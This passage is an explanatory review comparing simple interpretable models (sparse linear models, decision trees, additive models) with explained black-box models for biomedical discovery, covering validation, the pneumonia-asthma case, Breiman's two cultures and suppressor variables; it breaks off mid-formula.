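# Simple interpretable models and explained black-box models in biomedical discovery, and what simplicity costs in accuracy

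## What discovery asks of a model

Machine learning methods fit a mathematical model to data so that the model can predict an outcome from a set of measurements. Biomedical researchers use them to predict who will fall ill or respond to a drug, and also to look for the causes of disease. When researchers look for causes, prediction is only a means of finding the mechanism, the causal process in the organism that produces the outcome. They hope that a model that predicts the outcome well contains some clue to that process.

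Suppose a research group has blood samples from 200 people, half of whom have a certain disease, and has measured the activity of about 20,000 genes in each sample. Data that cover thousands of molecules at once are called omics data. In a model of these data, each gene's activity is a feature, or input variable. The group wants to know which genes drive the disease. It can fit an interpretable model, such as a weighted sum of eight genes or a decision tree with four yes-or-no questions, whose restricted form lets a person see how the inputs produce the output. Or it can fit a black-box model, such as a deep neural network or an ensemble of several hundred trees, whose computation is too complicated for a person to follow. The group then needs a post-hoc explanation, a summary of the model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. A common kind, the feature attribution,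 scores each gene's contribution to a prediction.

Watson (2021), in *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, sorts methods the same way, into "intrinsic" and "post-hoc". Many authors use "interpretable machine learning" for both kinds, so readers can't tell from the phrase in a title which kind a paper favours.

### Measuring prediction

For an outcome with two values, such as having a disease or not, the usual measure of prediction is the AUC. It is the share of all possible pairs of one person with the disease and one without in which the model gives the higher risk to the person who has it. The AUC is 0.5 for a model that guesses and 1 for a model that ranks every patient above every healthy person. The name stands for "area under the curve", because the AUC is also the area under a plot of true positives against false positives. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to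 support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, its AUC was 0.91, so it ranked about 91% of the nearly 200,000 possible pairs correctly. Dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would steer women with probable cancers away from the surgery they need, but the AUC would stay the same because it depends only on how the risks are ranked.

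With 20,000 genes and 200 samples, a high AUC is easy to get. A weighted sum of all the genes has 100 weights for every sample, and some choice of weights will almost always separate the patients from the healthy people perfectly, even if researchers shuffle the diagnoses first. A model overfits when it captures chance patterns in its training data that do not recur in new data. Regularisation, a penalty on the model's complexity during fitting, reduces overfitting but does not eliminate it.

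The group therefore has to test the model on samples not used to fit it. In tenfold cross-validation, the group splits the 200 samples into ten parts, fits the model on nine, and tests it on the tenth. It repeats this until each part has been the test set once, then averages the ten results. If the group first selects promising genes, it must select them again in every round, using only that round's 180 training samples. Otherwise, the test samples will have influenced the model.

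Cross-validation still tests the model on the population that supplied the training data. External validation uses people from another place, period or setting. ADNEX, for instance, came from patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, while the 894 women in the test joined between 2015 and 2019. The two kinds of test can give different results. *A review of model evaluation metrics for machine learning* cites a model of patient outcomes in schizophrenia drug trials that was accurate within the trial that supplied its training data but no better than chance in other trials. A researcher also needs a baseline, a deliberately simple predictor that a complex model must beat to justify its complexity.

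Hornaday, Werbicki and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning for the prediction of spontaneous preterm birth*, ran a study very close to the imagined one. They fitted five models to gene activity in blood from 165 pregnant women in Calgary, 51 of whom later gave birth prematurely. The models ranged from logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability, to a neural network. A random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, each grown on a random variation of the data, performed best. Its AUC was 0.99 on its training data, 0.54 on held-out parts of the Calgary data and 0.50 among 98 women in Detroit. The other four models did about as badly. Explaining the forest after seeing only its training AUC would have produced a list of genes that did not predict preterm birth, and the more readable logistic regressions would have produced a list no better.

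### Prediction, computation and disease

If the group's model does pass external validation, the group will know how well the model predicts but not yet how it computes its predictions. Even understanding that computation would not establish how the disease works.

Watson retells a well-known case of a neural network trained on hospital records of pneumonia patients. The network classed those with asthma as low-risk, which was accurate because the asthmatics in the records had a relatively good chance of survival. An explanation that asthma lowered the predicted risk would have described the computation correctly, but it would have been badly wrong to conclude that asthma makes pneumonia less dangerous. Doctors knew that asthmatics were in great danger and sent them straight to intensive care, and the extra care improved their chances.

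Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that better models and better explanations could not close the gap. Tests of prediction compare a model's outputs with observed outcomes, and tests of faithfulness compare an explanation with what the model actually computes. Neither test checks against the disease's mechanism, so a model and its explanation could score perfectly on both even if the model reaches the right answers by a different process from the biological one.

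Their main example is a set of networks that DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained to detect COVID-19 on chest radiographs. The explanation method correctly highlighted regions that drove the predictions, including the markers that distinguish left from right on the image. The markers helped predict the diagnosis because the positive and negative images came from different sources. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the prediction far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals, so external validation revealed this fault. It could not have revealed a reliance on the patient's posture, because posture had the same relation to the diagnosis in both of the study's datasets.

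The same mistake can happen with gene data. If gene A drives the disease and also switches on gene B, the two rise and fall together, and a model that uses only B can have the same AUC as a model that uses only A wherever the link between them holds. An experiment that alters one gene and leaves the other alone will distinguish the two models, but adding more patients of the same kind will not. Oh and Jin conclude that a reliable model with a faithful explanation can supply candidate hypotheses, provided that outside theory or experiments support them. Their reasoning about black boxes also applies to readable models. A sparse linear model, which gives weight to only a few features, needs no separate explanation that might be unfaithful, but it can still put all its weight on gene B.

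### The argument for simple models

The argument for fitting a simple model rests on four premises:

1. People can read simple models.
2. What they read there bears on the biology, and not only on the model.
3. The restriction to a simple form costs little accuracy.
4. A black box with a post-hoc explanation does not serve as well.

The argument for using only simple models in discovery depends on three conditions. The model must be small enough to understand, and a weighted sum of 3,000 genes is not, even though its form is simple. It must also predict well, because otherwise researchers would understand the model clearly but it would describe the biology badly. Finally, explanations of black-box models must work less well, or there would be no benefit in restricting researchers to simple ones.

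In research, a model's link to biology matters most. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) supports this link by arguing that each part of a traditional scientific model represents something in the world. Its example is a linear model that predicts a Portuguese pupil's mathematics grade as 10.46 plus 0.77 for every point by which the pupil's grade in Portuguese exceeds the average. The 0.77 measures how strongly the two grades are related. A neural network that also used all the other recorded attributes cut the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its weights has a meaning of its own, because the effect of each depends on all the rest. The interpretation of the linear model is only as reliable as the model's assumptions, such as a straight-line relation between the grades.

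For omics data, Pržulj and Malod-Dognin (2025) make the case more strongly in *Simplicity within biological complexity*. They ask whether the field has lost itself in complexity, urge researchers to look for simple principles, and advise against drawing conclusions about human health from black-box models. They argue largely from Occam's razor and from the cost and unpredictability of very large models. It is still a hope that such principles exist, and they acknowledge that there are only hints of them so far.

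### The opposing position

Those who disagree argue that many genes act together, with thresholds and interactions, and that a short equation leaves most of this out. On this view, a model that predicts better has captured more of these effects, so researchers should build the best predictor available and then probe it.

The classic statement of this view is *Statistical Modeling* (2001), in which the statistician Leo Breiman described two cultures. In the data-modelling culture, statisticians assume that the data came from a process of a certain form, such as a linear regression, then estimate its parameters and interpret them. In the algorithmic culture, they treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on new cases. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data-modelling culture and thought it had led them to questionable conclusions. What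 they learned from a fitted model was "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". Oh and Jin give much the same warning about black boxes, 25 years after Breiman gave it about simple models. Breiman's remedy was to seek accuracy first and then try to understand where it came from.

Breiman concluded that more accurate models give more reliable information about the underlying mechanism. His best evidence came from 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables recorded for each. A baseline that predicts survival for everyone has an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression lowered this to 17.4% and a random forest to 12.3%. Judging by the regression's weights, variables 7 and 11 looked most important, but a regression on those two alone did worse than the baseline, at 22.9%. To find which variables mattered to the forest, Breiman shuffled the values of one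 variable at a time and measured how much the error rose. Variables 12 and 17 stood out, and they turned out to be close substitutes for each other. A forest that used either one alone had an error rate of 14.3%.

The sample is small, and the gap between the regression and the forest amounts to about eight patients. A logistic regression on variable 12 alone had an error rate of 15.7%, lower than that of the regression on all 19 variables. This supports the case for simple models, although it took a black box to find the variable. These results don't show that variable 12 causes death. Breiman's nearest case to the gene study, 81 lymphoma samples with 4,682 genes, has a similar limit. The forest scored every gene, and the support for the scores was that other algorithmic methods gave consistent results.

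Two statisticians who replied to Breiman in the same issue distinguished prediction from understanding. David Cox accepted that a purely empirical predictor may be best when future cases resemble past ones, as in flood forecasting. But he thought that predicting the effect of a change, such as what would happen to cancer rates if doctors cut their use of X-rays by 10%, is increasingly tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. The gene study also concerns the effect of a change, namely what would happen to patients if a drug turned this gene down. Bradley Efron pointed out that the hepatitis study was partly meant to improve understanding of the disease, and that prediction alone is only occasionally enough.

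Freiesleben and colleagues nonetheless agree with Breiman that probing a model is useful. Even if no single weight in a network represents anything, a researcher can analyze the model as a whole, for instance by measuring how its average prediction changes with one feature. With suitable methods, the results describe the data as well as the model. However, they describe associations, and interpreting them as causes requires further assumptions.

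### Decisions and discoveries

The best-known recent case for simple models is mainly about decisions rather than discovery. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, published in a journal in 2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that courts and hospitals should use interpretable models, because explanations of black boxes are often unreliable and accuracy need not suffer. Rudin said the paper was mainly relevant to high-stakes decisions and to troubleshooting models. It uses "explanation" to mean an understanding of how a model works, not how the world works. Discovery comes up chiefly in a reply to the belief that black boxes uncover hidden patterns. Rudin answered that if a pattern is important enough to improve a black box's predictions, an interpretable model might also find it, if a researcher can build one.

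*Learning from learning machines* (2021) defines interpretability as how well a scientist can use a model as a lens to observe properties of the world, such as cause and effect. A three-line rule for predicting rearrest could be fully interpretable in Rudin's sense but barely interpretable in this one.

A researcher whose aim is discovery can tolerate a misleading explanation more easily than a judge or a doctor can. Judges and doctors apply the model's output to a person, who is owed an account of what the model computes. In the gene study, nobody treats a patient based on the model, and the group can stop using it once they have a list of genes to test in the laboratory. A misleading explanation would lead to failed experiments, but those experiments would also reveal the error. Watson also notes that people who look inside a model to audit it for bias or guard against unexpected errors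 do so because something may be wrong with it, whereas people who look for mechanisms assume that it has found a true signal.

Discovery requires more stability than clinical use does. Stability is how much the selected features stay the same when the data change slightly or the random seed changes. A clinic could use either of two equally accurate models that rely on different genes, but researchers would draw different conclusions about the disease from each. Instability is a particular problem for simple models. Breiman found that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same error.

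Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, see no general reason to prefer a simple model or an explained black box, as long as the interpretation is accurate. A simple model must fit the data well and come close to the process that generated them. For example, the weights of a linear regression reflect the importance of genes only if the true relation is at least roughly linear. A black box must meet the same requirement, and its explanation must also capture the process. The simple model can therefore fail in fewer ways, but its restricted form makes the shared requirement harder to meet. Only comparisons on real data can show how often it fails.

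## How linear models, decision trees and additive models are read

The first premise of the argument for simple models is that people can read them. *ML interpretability* (Räz, 2024) defines reading narrowly enough that this premise can be tested on its own. People can read a model to the extent that they understand the function it computes, including which inputs produce which output and how the output changes when an input changes. They can understand this without knowing whether the function resembles anything in the organism.

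### Logistic regression

For an outcome with two values, the usual weighted sum is logistic regression. If p is the probability of disease and x₁ to xₙ are the features, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds. A risk of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. The model adds up contributions to the logarithm of the odds because the logarithm can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. Each coefficient β is how much the log-odds rise when its feature rises by one unit and the other features stay the same.

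Suppose a gene has a coefficient of 0.7. One more unit of activity adds 0.7 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^0.7, or about 2. This multiplier is called the odds ratio. For a person whose risk was 10%, the log-odds go from −2.20 to −1.50 and the odds from 0.11 to 0.22, so the risk becomes 0.22 / 1.22, or about 18%. The odds roughly double at any starting risk, but the rise in percentage points varies. A risk of 1% becomes about 2%, and a risk of 50% becomes about 67%.

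The coefficient also depends on the unit. If researchers record gene activity as a base-2 logarithm, an increase of one unit means that activity doubles. They can compare the coefficients of two genes only if the genes' values are on the same scale, so they usually divide each gene's values by their standard deviation first.

### Lasso and elastic net

In the gene study, nearly all the sets of coefficients that fit the training data perfectly give some weight to every one of the 20,000 genes. The lasso is a form of regularisation that produces a short list instead. It chooses the coefficients that minimise

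loss + λ(|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₙ|)

The loss measures how badly the predictions fit the training data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation. The elastic net adds a penalty on the squares of the coefficients:

loss + λ[α(|β₁| + … + |βₙ|) + ½(1 − α)(β₁² + … + βₙ²)]

Setting α to 1 gives the lasso. Setting it to 0 gives ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients but keeps every gene.

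It is easiest to see why some coefficients become zero in a linear regression on standardised, uncorrelated genes, because the penalty then acts on each gene separately. The lasso moves each gene's unpenalised coefficient towards zero by λ, stopping if it reaches zero. With λ at 0.25, coefficients of 0.90, 0.30 and −0.10 become 0.65, 0.05 and 0. Ridge regression with the same λ divides each coefficient by 1.25, which gives 0.72, 0.24 and −0.08. The elastic net with α at 0.5 gives 0.69, 0.16 and 0.

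The lasso can remove genes from the model because its penalty grows by λ for each unit of a coefficient's size, however small the coefficient is. A gene stays in only if raising its coefficient from zero improves the fit by more than λ per unit. A penalty on squared coefficients barely grows near zero, so it never gives a reason to remove a gene altogether. Most of the 20,000 genes will be only weakly related to the disease, and the lasso sets their coefficients to zero. With 200 samples, it normally keeps no more than 200 genes, and often far fewer.

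The lasso and the elastic net treat similar genes differently. If two genes rise and fall together almost perfectly, the model can put a weight of 1 on one of them or 0.5 on each. The absolute values add up to 1 either way, so the lasso penalty does little to favor keeping both, and the lasso tends to drop one. The elastic net also penalizes the squares of the weights, which add up to 1 if one gene has all the weight but only 0.5 if the two share it, so it tends to keep both. Its list of genes is longer but less likely to leave out a gene merely because a near-duplicate is present. With either method, the genes on the list can change when the samples change.

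The penalty also shrinks the coefficients that remain in the model, as it did when 0.90 became 0.65, so an odds ratio from a lasso model is usually closer to 1 than it would be without the penalty.

### Decision trees

A decision tree sorts cases into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions and gives every case in a group the same prediction. As Räz describes it, the standard algorithm, CART (classification and regression trees), tries every feature at every threshold that occurs in the data and keeps the split that gives the best predictions in the two resulting groups. It repeats this within each group until the tree reaches a set size, then prunes branches that improve accuracy too little to justify their size.

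When the outcome is a diagnosis, a common way to compare splits is the Gini impurity, 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of ill people in a group. It is the chance that two random draws from the group, with replacement, have different diagnoses. Among 200 people of whom half are ill, it is 0.50. Suppose the algorithm is comparing these two splits:

| Split on | Above the threshold | Below the threshold | Impurity above and below | Weighted average |
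|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene A | 90 ill, 20 healthy | 10 ill, 80 healthy | 0.30 and 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Gene B | 60 ill, 0 healthy | 40 ill, 100 healthy | 0 and 0.41 | 0.29 |

The algorithm splits on gene A because that gives a lower average impurity, even though gene B picks out 60 ill people without error. Gene B may appear further down the tree or not at all.

CART is greedy, meaning it takes the best split available at each step and never revises it. This can make it miss combinations of variables. Suppose people fall ill if exactly one of two genes is active, and all four combinations are equally common. Splitting on either gene leaves both groups half ill, so impurity stays at 0.50 and a greedy algorithm has no basis for choosing either split. Yet a tree that splits on one gene and then on the other in both branches would classify everyone correctly.

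Algorithms for optimal sparse trees compare whole trees instead of single splits. A typical one minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

where a leaf is a group at the end of a branch. With λ at 0.01, an extra leaf is worth having only if it corrects more than two of the 200 diagnoses. There are far too many possible trees to check one by one. For each partly built tree, the algorithm therefore calculates the best score that any completed version could reach. If that is worse than the best complete tree found so far, it discards all the completed versions at once. When nothing remains to be checked, the best tree found is provably the best there is.

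The proof applies to the training data and this particular score, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy in new patients. The search also slows steeply as the number of possible splits grows, so a study of 20,000 genes would have to select a subset of them first. The reader gets a tree with no more leaves than its accuracy requires, whereas a greedy tree can be larger than necessary.

### Rules that compare two genes

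The simplest model in use for omics data has only one question: is gene A more active than gene B in this sample? Researchers call the method top-scoring pairs. It scores each pair of genes by how much the answer differs between the two groups:

score = |share of ill people with A above B − share of healthy people with A above B|

If gene A is more active than gene B in 88 of 100 patients and 9 of 100 healthy people, the pair scores 0.79, the difference between the two proportions. The method scores every pair, about 200 million for 20,000 genes, and keeps the one with the highest score. A common extension keeps several pairs and combines their votes.

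The rule compares two measurements within one sample, without coefficients or thresholds. Its prediction therefore stays the same if one laboratory's equipment reads every gene 30% too high, whereas the prediction of a lasso model with fixed coefficients would change.

Such a rule is easy to follow but also easy to overinterpret. The order of the two genes may differ between patients and healthy people because A is more active in patients, B is less active, or both, and the rule doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The difference may also be due to chance, because the rule is chosen from so many candidates. The best of 200 million pairs would probably score 0.3 or more even if researchers shuffled the diagnoses.

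### Additive models with pairwise terms

Logistic regression forces each feature to act in a straight line on the log-odds. If both very low and very high blood pressure are dangerous, no single coefficient can express it. A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces each coefficient with a curve. Adding terms for selected pairs of features gives the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome is its probability, and g turns it into log-odds. Each fⱼ is a curve that gives one feature's contribution at each of its values. Each fᵢⱼ is a surface that gives the extra contribution of two features at each combination of their values, and readers can view it as a heat map. If every fⱼ is a straight line and there are no fᵢⱼ terms, the model is a logistic regression.

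Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, built additive models from many very small trees. Their method first fits a curve for each feature, then ranks pairs of features by how much of the remaining error they explain. Cross-validation determines how many pairs to keep.

### Pneumonia and asthma

Their best-known example is the asthma case that Watson retells. It comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

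The researchers found the dangerous pattern in a less accurate system that learned readable rules, although people often say they found it inside the network. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying, and the researchers concluded that the networks must have learned it too. They could have fixed that fault, for instance by retraining the networks without the asthma feature. They rejected the networks because there might be other faults of the same kind that nobody could see. For example, if pregnant women had also received unusually intensive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowered the risk of dying. The researchers chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one coefficient.

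Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.9%) died. It had 46 features, including age, other illnesses, blood tests and findings from chest X-rays. They fitted five models to 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost, an ensemble of trees built in sequence | 0.849 |
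| Additive model, single features only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairwise terms | 0.858 |

The scores differ by at most 0.015, so the order of the models matters less than the additive models doing no worse than the two black boxes. Part of their advantage over logistic regression came from their curves. For the regression, medical experts had divided age and other continuous measurements into ranges. When Caruana and colleagues gave the pairwise model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

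The final model had 56 terms, shown as a graph for each of the 46 features and a heat map for each of 10 pairs of features, out of 1,035 possible pairs. The graph for age is flat at −0.27 up to the age of 50, climbs steeply from the late sixties and reaches about +0.35 at 86. That difference of 0.62 in log-odds nearly doubles the odds of death, other things being equal. The graph for asthma shows a lower risk for patients with asthma than for those without it.

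That was true of the patients in the data because asthmatics received intensive care. But the project needed an estimate of how dangerous a patient's condition would be without admission, and the records contained only what happened after the hospital had chosen a treatment. A hospital that followed the model might have sent home some of the people who most needed to be admitted.

The graph contains no information about intensive care. Readers noticed the pattern because it contradicted what they knew about asthma, and they could explain it because they knew how hospitals treat asthmatics. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause but did not establish it. An equally false but medically plausible pattern would have been much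 harder to notice.

Other graphs showed oddities in the records. The heart rate graph had a strange shape because the database had no heart rates between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently recorded every normal or unmeasured rate as zero, the value for 91% of patients.

A reader who distrusts a term can delete it or redraw its graph. The method shifts every graph to average zero over the training data, so deleting a term does not change the average log-odds. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the graphs as causal, because adding or removing a feature and refitting the model would change the graphs of any features correlated with it.

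### What makes these models readable

Räz looked for a property that all these models share and that would explain why people can read them, but found no single one. A linear model is readable because of the form of its equation. Each coefficient gives the effect of one feature, the effects simply add up, and a feature has the same effect everywhere, so someone who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves at every other. (For logistic regression, this holds for the log-odds.)

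None of this applies to trees, whose predictions jump at thresholds. A tree's behaviour in one group of patients gives no information about its behaviour in another. A tree is readable because a short series of questions describes each group. Readers start with the whole population and divide it into groups, whereas with a linear model they start with single features and combine them. Only a function that predicts the same value for everyone is both a linear model and a tree.

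To read an additive model, one first sees from the equation that each feature contributes separately, then looks at a plot of each contribution. This works because a function of one or two features can be plotted as a curve or a surface.

Räz concludes that readability is a matter of degree and identifies four things that reduce it:

- more input features
- a larger model, with more non-zero coefficients or more splits
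- more complicated curves for single features
- interactions that involve more features or take a more complicated form

Strength on one of these four criteria can offset weakness on another. A tree with four questions may combine four features, more than a plot can show, and still be easy to follow because each step is simple. A tree or a sparse linear model also stays readable when there are 20,000 genes to choose from, because a reader can ignore the genes it doesn't use. Deep neural networks do badly on all four criteria.

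Räz also uses a distinction drawn by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. A model is simulatable if a person can work through all of it, from the inputs to the prediction, and decomposable if each part has its own meaning. A rule that compares two genes is both. A linear model with 300 genes is decomposable, because each coefficient still has the meaning given above, but not simulatable, because nobody could keep all 300 in mind or judge how they combine.

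The second model that Caruana and colleagues built predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and it had 3,956 features and 4,456 terms. Instead of presenting the whole model, the researchers took three patients and listed the six terms that raised each one's risk most. For one patient, with a predicted risk of 93%, all six were drugs, mainly for chemotherapy and its side effects. Together they added more than 1.5 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by more than four. A doctor can make sense of that list, but it explains only one patient's prediction and covers a small part of the model.

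Decomposability is often enough for discovery. A group that wants candidate genes for laboratory experiments doesn't need to calculate predictions by hand, but it does need a short list in which each item has a clear meaning by itself. A model with hundreds of coefficients doesn't provide a short list. The splits in a deep tree don't have separate meanings, because a split near the bottom applies only to people who have met every condition above it. A tree with ten levels can have over a thousand leaves.

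### Additive models that are hard to read

Pairwise terms make an additive model more flexible, but they spread a feature's effect over several plots. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives an example from bicycle rental data. In a model with pairwise terms, the effect of the time of day consisted of one curve and seven surfaces. No single plot showed how rentals changed between 8 and 10 in the morning, because the change depended on all the features that interacted with the time of day.

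The paper proposes replacing the surfaces with several curves for one feature, each applying under a simple condition. The hour of the day has one curve for working days, with peaks at the morning and evening commute, and another for days off, with one broad peak around midday. In an online test, 25 people used both kinds of plot to answer questions about the effect of the hour. They got 54% right with the conditional curves and 34% with the curve and heat maps. The 13 participants who described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning did no better than the rest with the heat maps, getting 31% right.

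The test was small, used a single dataset and did not balance the order in which participants saw the two formats, so the 20-point difference is uncertain. The low scores are more informative, since participants got almost half the answers wrong even with the format designed to be easy. Making the new models readable also reduced their accuracy, which was lower than that of a leading pairwise model on 8 of 14 regression datasets.

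In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the curves and surfaces of current additive models are often so irregular that a specialist can't check them against existing knowledge. Koike therefore allows each pair of features only one smooth hill or valley. On Titanic passenger data, three such terms were enough for a usable model, including a hill for women in first class and a valley for older passengers in third class. With 15 terms, the method roughly matched ordinary additive models on six datasets. Koike did not test whether people understood these simpler shapes better.

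Smoothing a curve can remove irregularities that may be real. The pneumonia model's curve for age has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues thought that the jump at 67 might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance, and that the one at 86 might be an artefact or might come from doctors treating very old patients differently. When they fitted smoother curves, the jumps disappeared and the accuracy fell to near that of logistic regression. A jump can prompt a reader to look for a cause, but the curve alone doesn't show whether the jump is real.

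### Redundant conditions in trees

The natural way to explain a tree's prediction for one person is to list the conditions on the path to that person's leaf. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, show that this list often contains conditions that don't affect the prediction. Suppose a tree splits first on gene A and then, in both branches, on gene B, and predicts disease whenever B is high. For someone with high A and high B, the path includes both conditions, but the prediction would have been the same with low A.

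A reader would notice this in such a small tree. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give a harder example, a tree for judging positions in noughts and crosses. They adapted it from a tree in a 2019 paper by Hu, Rudin and Seltzer on optimal sparse trees, so trees built by non-greedy algorithms can also contain redundant conditions. One path has five conditions. Two of them are enough to determine the prediction, which stays the same under all eight combinations of the other three. To see this in the diagram, a reader has to follow several other branches and compare their predictions.

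A full explanation of a prediction can be defined as a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take, and none of which can be removed without losing that guarantee. It has been proved that in some decision trees, a path tests every feature even though the value of one feature would be enough to guarantee the prediction.

They also measured redundancy in trees trained on public datasets and limited to six or eight levels. The average share of redundant conditions varied by dataset, reaching about 60% in the worst. In a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease, one path to a positive diagnosis has 19 conditions, of which at least 10 are redundant.

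Decision lists, which are ordered series of if-then rules, have the same problem. Each rule also depends on the ones before it, so a rule read alone can be wrong as well as too long. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that even deciding whether any change to the features would change a list's prediction is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

They conclude that even interpretable models need explanations computed by a separate algorithm. This follows if a model is interpretable only when a person can find the shortest correct reason by eye, which is a strict standard. A path with redundant conditions still correctly describes how the tree reached its prediction. Their algorithm removed the redundancy in a fraction of a second, and the shortened explanation is also guaranteed to be true of the tree.

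Redundant tests on a path can mislead a biologist, which is worse for discovery than the extra length. A biologist who reads down the path will assume that each gene on it mattered for the patients who follow it, and may plan an experiment around one that had no influence on their prediction. The gene may still matter elsewhere in the tree, in which case the biologist would be wrong about which patients it concerns.

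### Whether readers notice a model's mistakes

Readable models are supposed to let people see when a model is wrong, as the researchers did with asthma. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018).

Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear regression that used either two or eight features. Half of each group saw the model's coefficients, and the other half saw the model as a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented. In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

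People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions, which supports the premise in its plainest sense. But with eight features, people who saw the coefficients were worse at guessing the predictions than any other group, including those who saw no coefficients.

Seeing the coefficients did not help people use the model. On ordinary apartments, people given the clear two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than people given the eight-feature black box, although their estimates would have been more accurate if they had.

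To test whether participants corrected the model's mistakes, the experiment used an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so it priced this apartment much too high. Participants who could see the coefficients corrected this price less than those who could not. The second experiment, with prices closer to the American average, gave the same result. For a less extreme apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's price.

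In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model, and those who saw the coefficients no longer did worse than those who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients had drawn attention away from the apartment itself, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People who saw the coefficients again did worse when there was no warning, but the groups did not differ significantly when there was one.

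The participants were members of the public who priced one apartment after another for a small payment. A biologist may study a model for weeks, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that experts might behave differently. The team's own preparation for the experiment was closer to a biologist's work. They needed an apartment that the model would misprice badly, and they found one by looking at the coefficient for bathrooms. Unlike the participants, they were examining the model itself and knew which kind of error they were looking for.

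## What a coefficient or a split says about biology

The second premise of the argument for simple models is that reading them tells us something about the biology. Readers of a sparse linear model usually assume that a gene with a large coefficient has something to do with the disease and that a gene missing from the model does not. They also assume that a coefficient's sign shows whether the gene is associated with more or less disease. Each of these assumptions can be wrong even when the model predicts well.

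### Suppressor variables

Suppose that the measured activity of gene 1 is the sum of a disease signal, y, and a disturbance, n, such as the effect of the hours a blood sample waited before freezing. Gene 2 responds to the waiting time in the same way but has no connection with the disease:

x₁ = y + n

x₂ = n

The best predictor of y is x₁ − x₂, which removes the disturbance completely. Gene 2 has no relation to the disease, and a model that used it alone would have an AUC of 0.5. But the coefficients are 1 for gene 1 and −1 for gene 2, so a reader would conclude that the two genes are equally important and that gene 2 protects against the disease.

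The model still needs gene 2. Suppose a patient has a signal of 1 and a disturbance of 3, while a healthy person has a signal of 0 and a disturbance of 4. Gene 1 reads 4 in both people, so gene 1 alone can't distinguish them. Subtracting the gene 2 reading from the gene 1 reading gives 4 − 3 = 1 for the patient and 4 − 4 = 0 for the healthy person.

Statisticians call a feature like gene 2 a suppressor variable. The example comes from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), where it is meant for researchers looking for the brain regions behind a mental task. There, x₁ and x₂ are two sensors, and the disturbance might be the heartbeat. In another case constructed for the paper, sensor 1 alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the task and sensor 2, the suppressor, had a correlation of 0.04. The best linear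 combination reached 0.92 but gave sensor 2 twice the weight of sensor 1, so a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

Clinical data can contain suppressors too. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model predicts the disease better if it adjusts blood pressure for age. It therefore gives age a nonzero coefficient, and a reader may mistake age for a risk factor.

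### Turning weights into activation patterns

The 2013 paper also gives a correction for linear models. The weights show how to extract the signal from the features. To find out which features contain the signal, one has to calculate how strongly each feature varies together with the model's output. If w is the list of weights, Σₓ the table of covariances between the features and ŝ the model's output, the activation pattern is

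a = Σₓw / var(ŝ)

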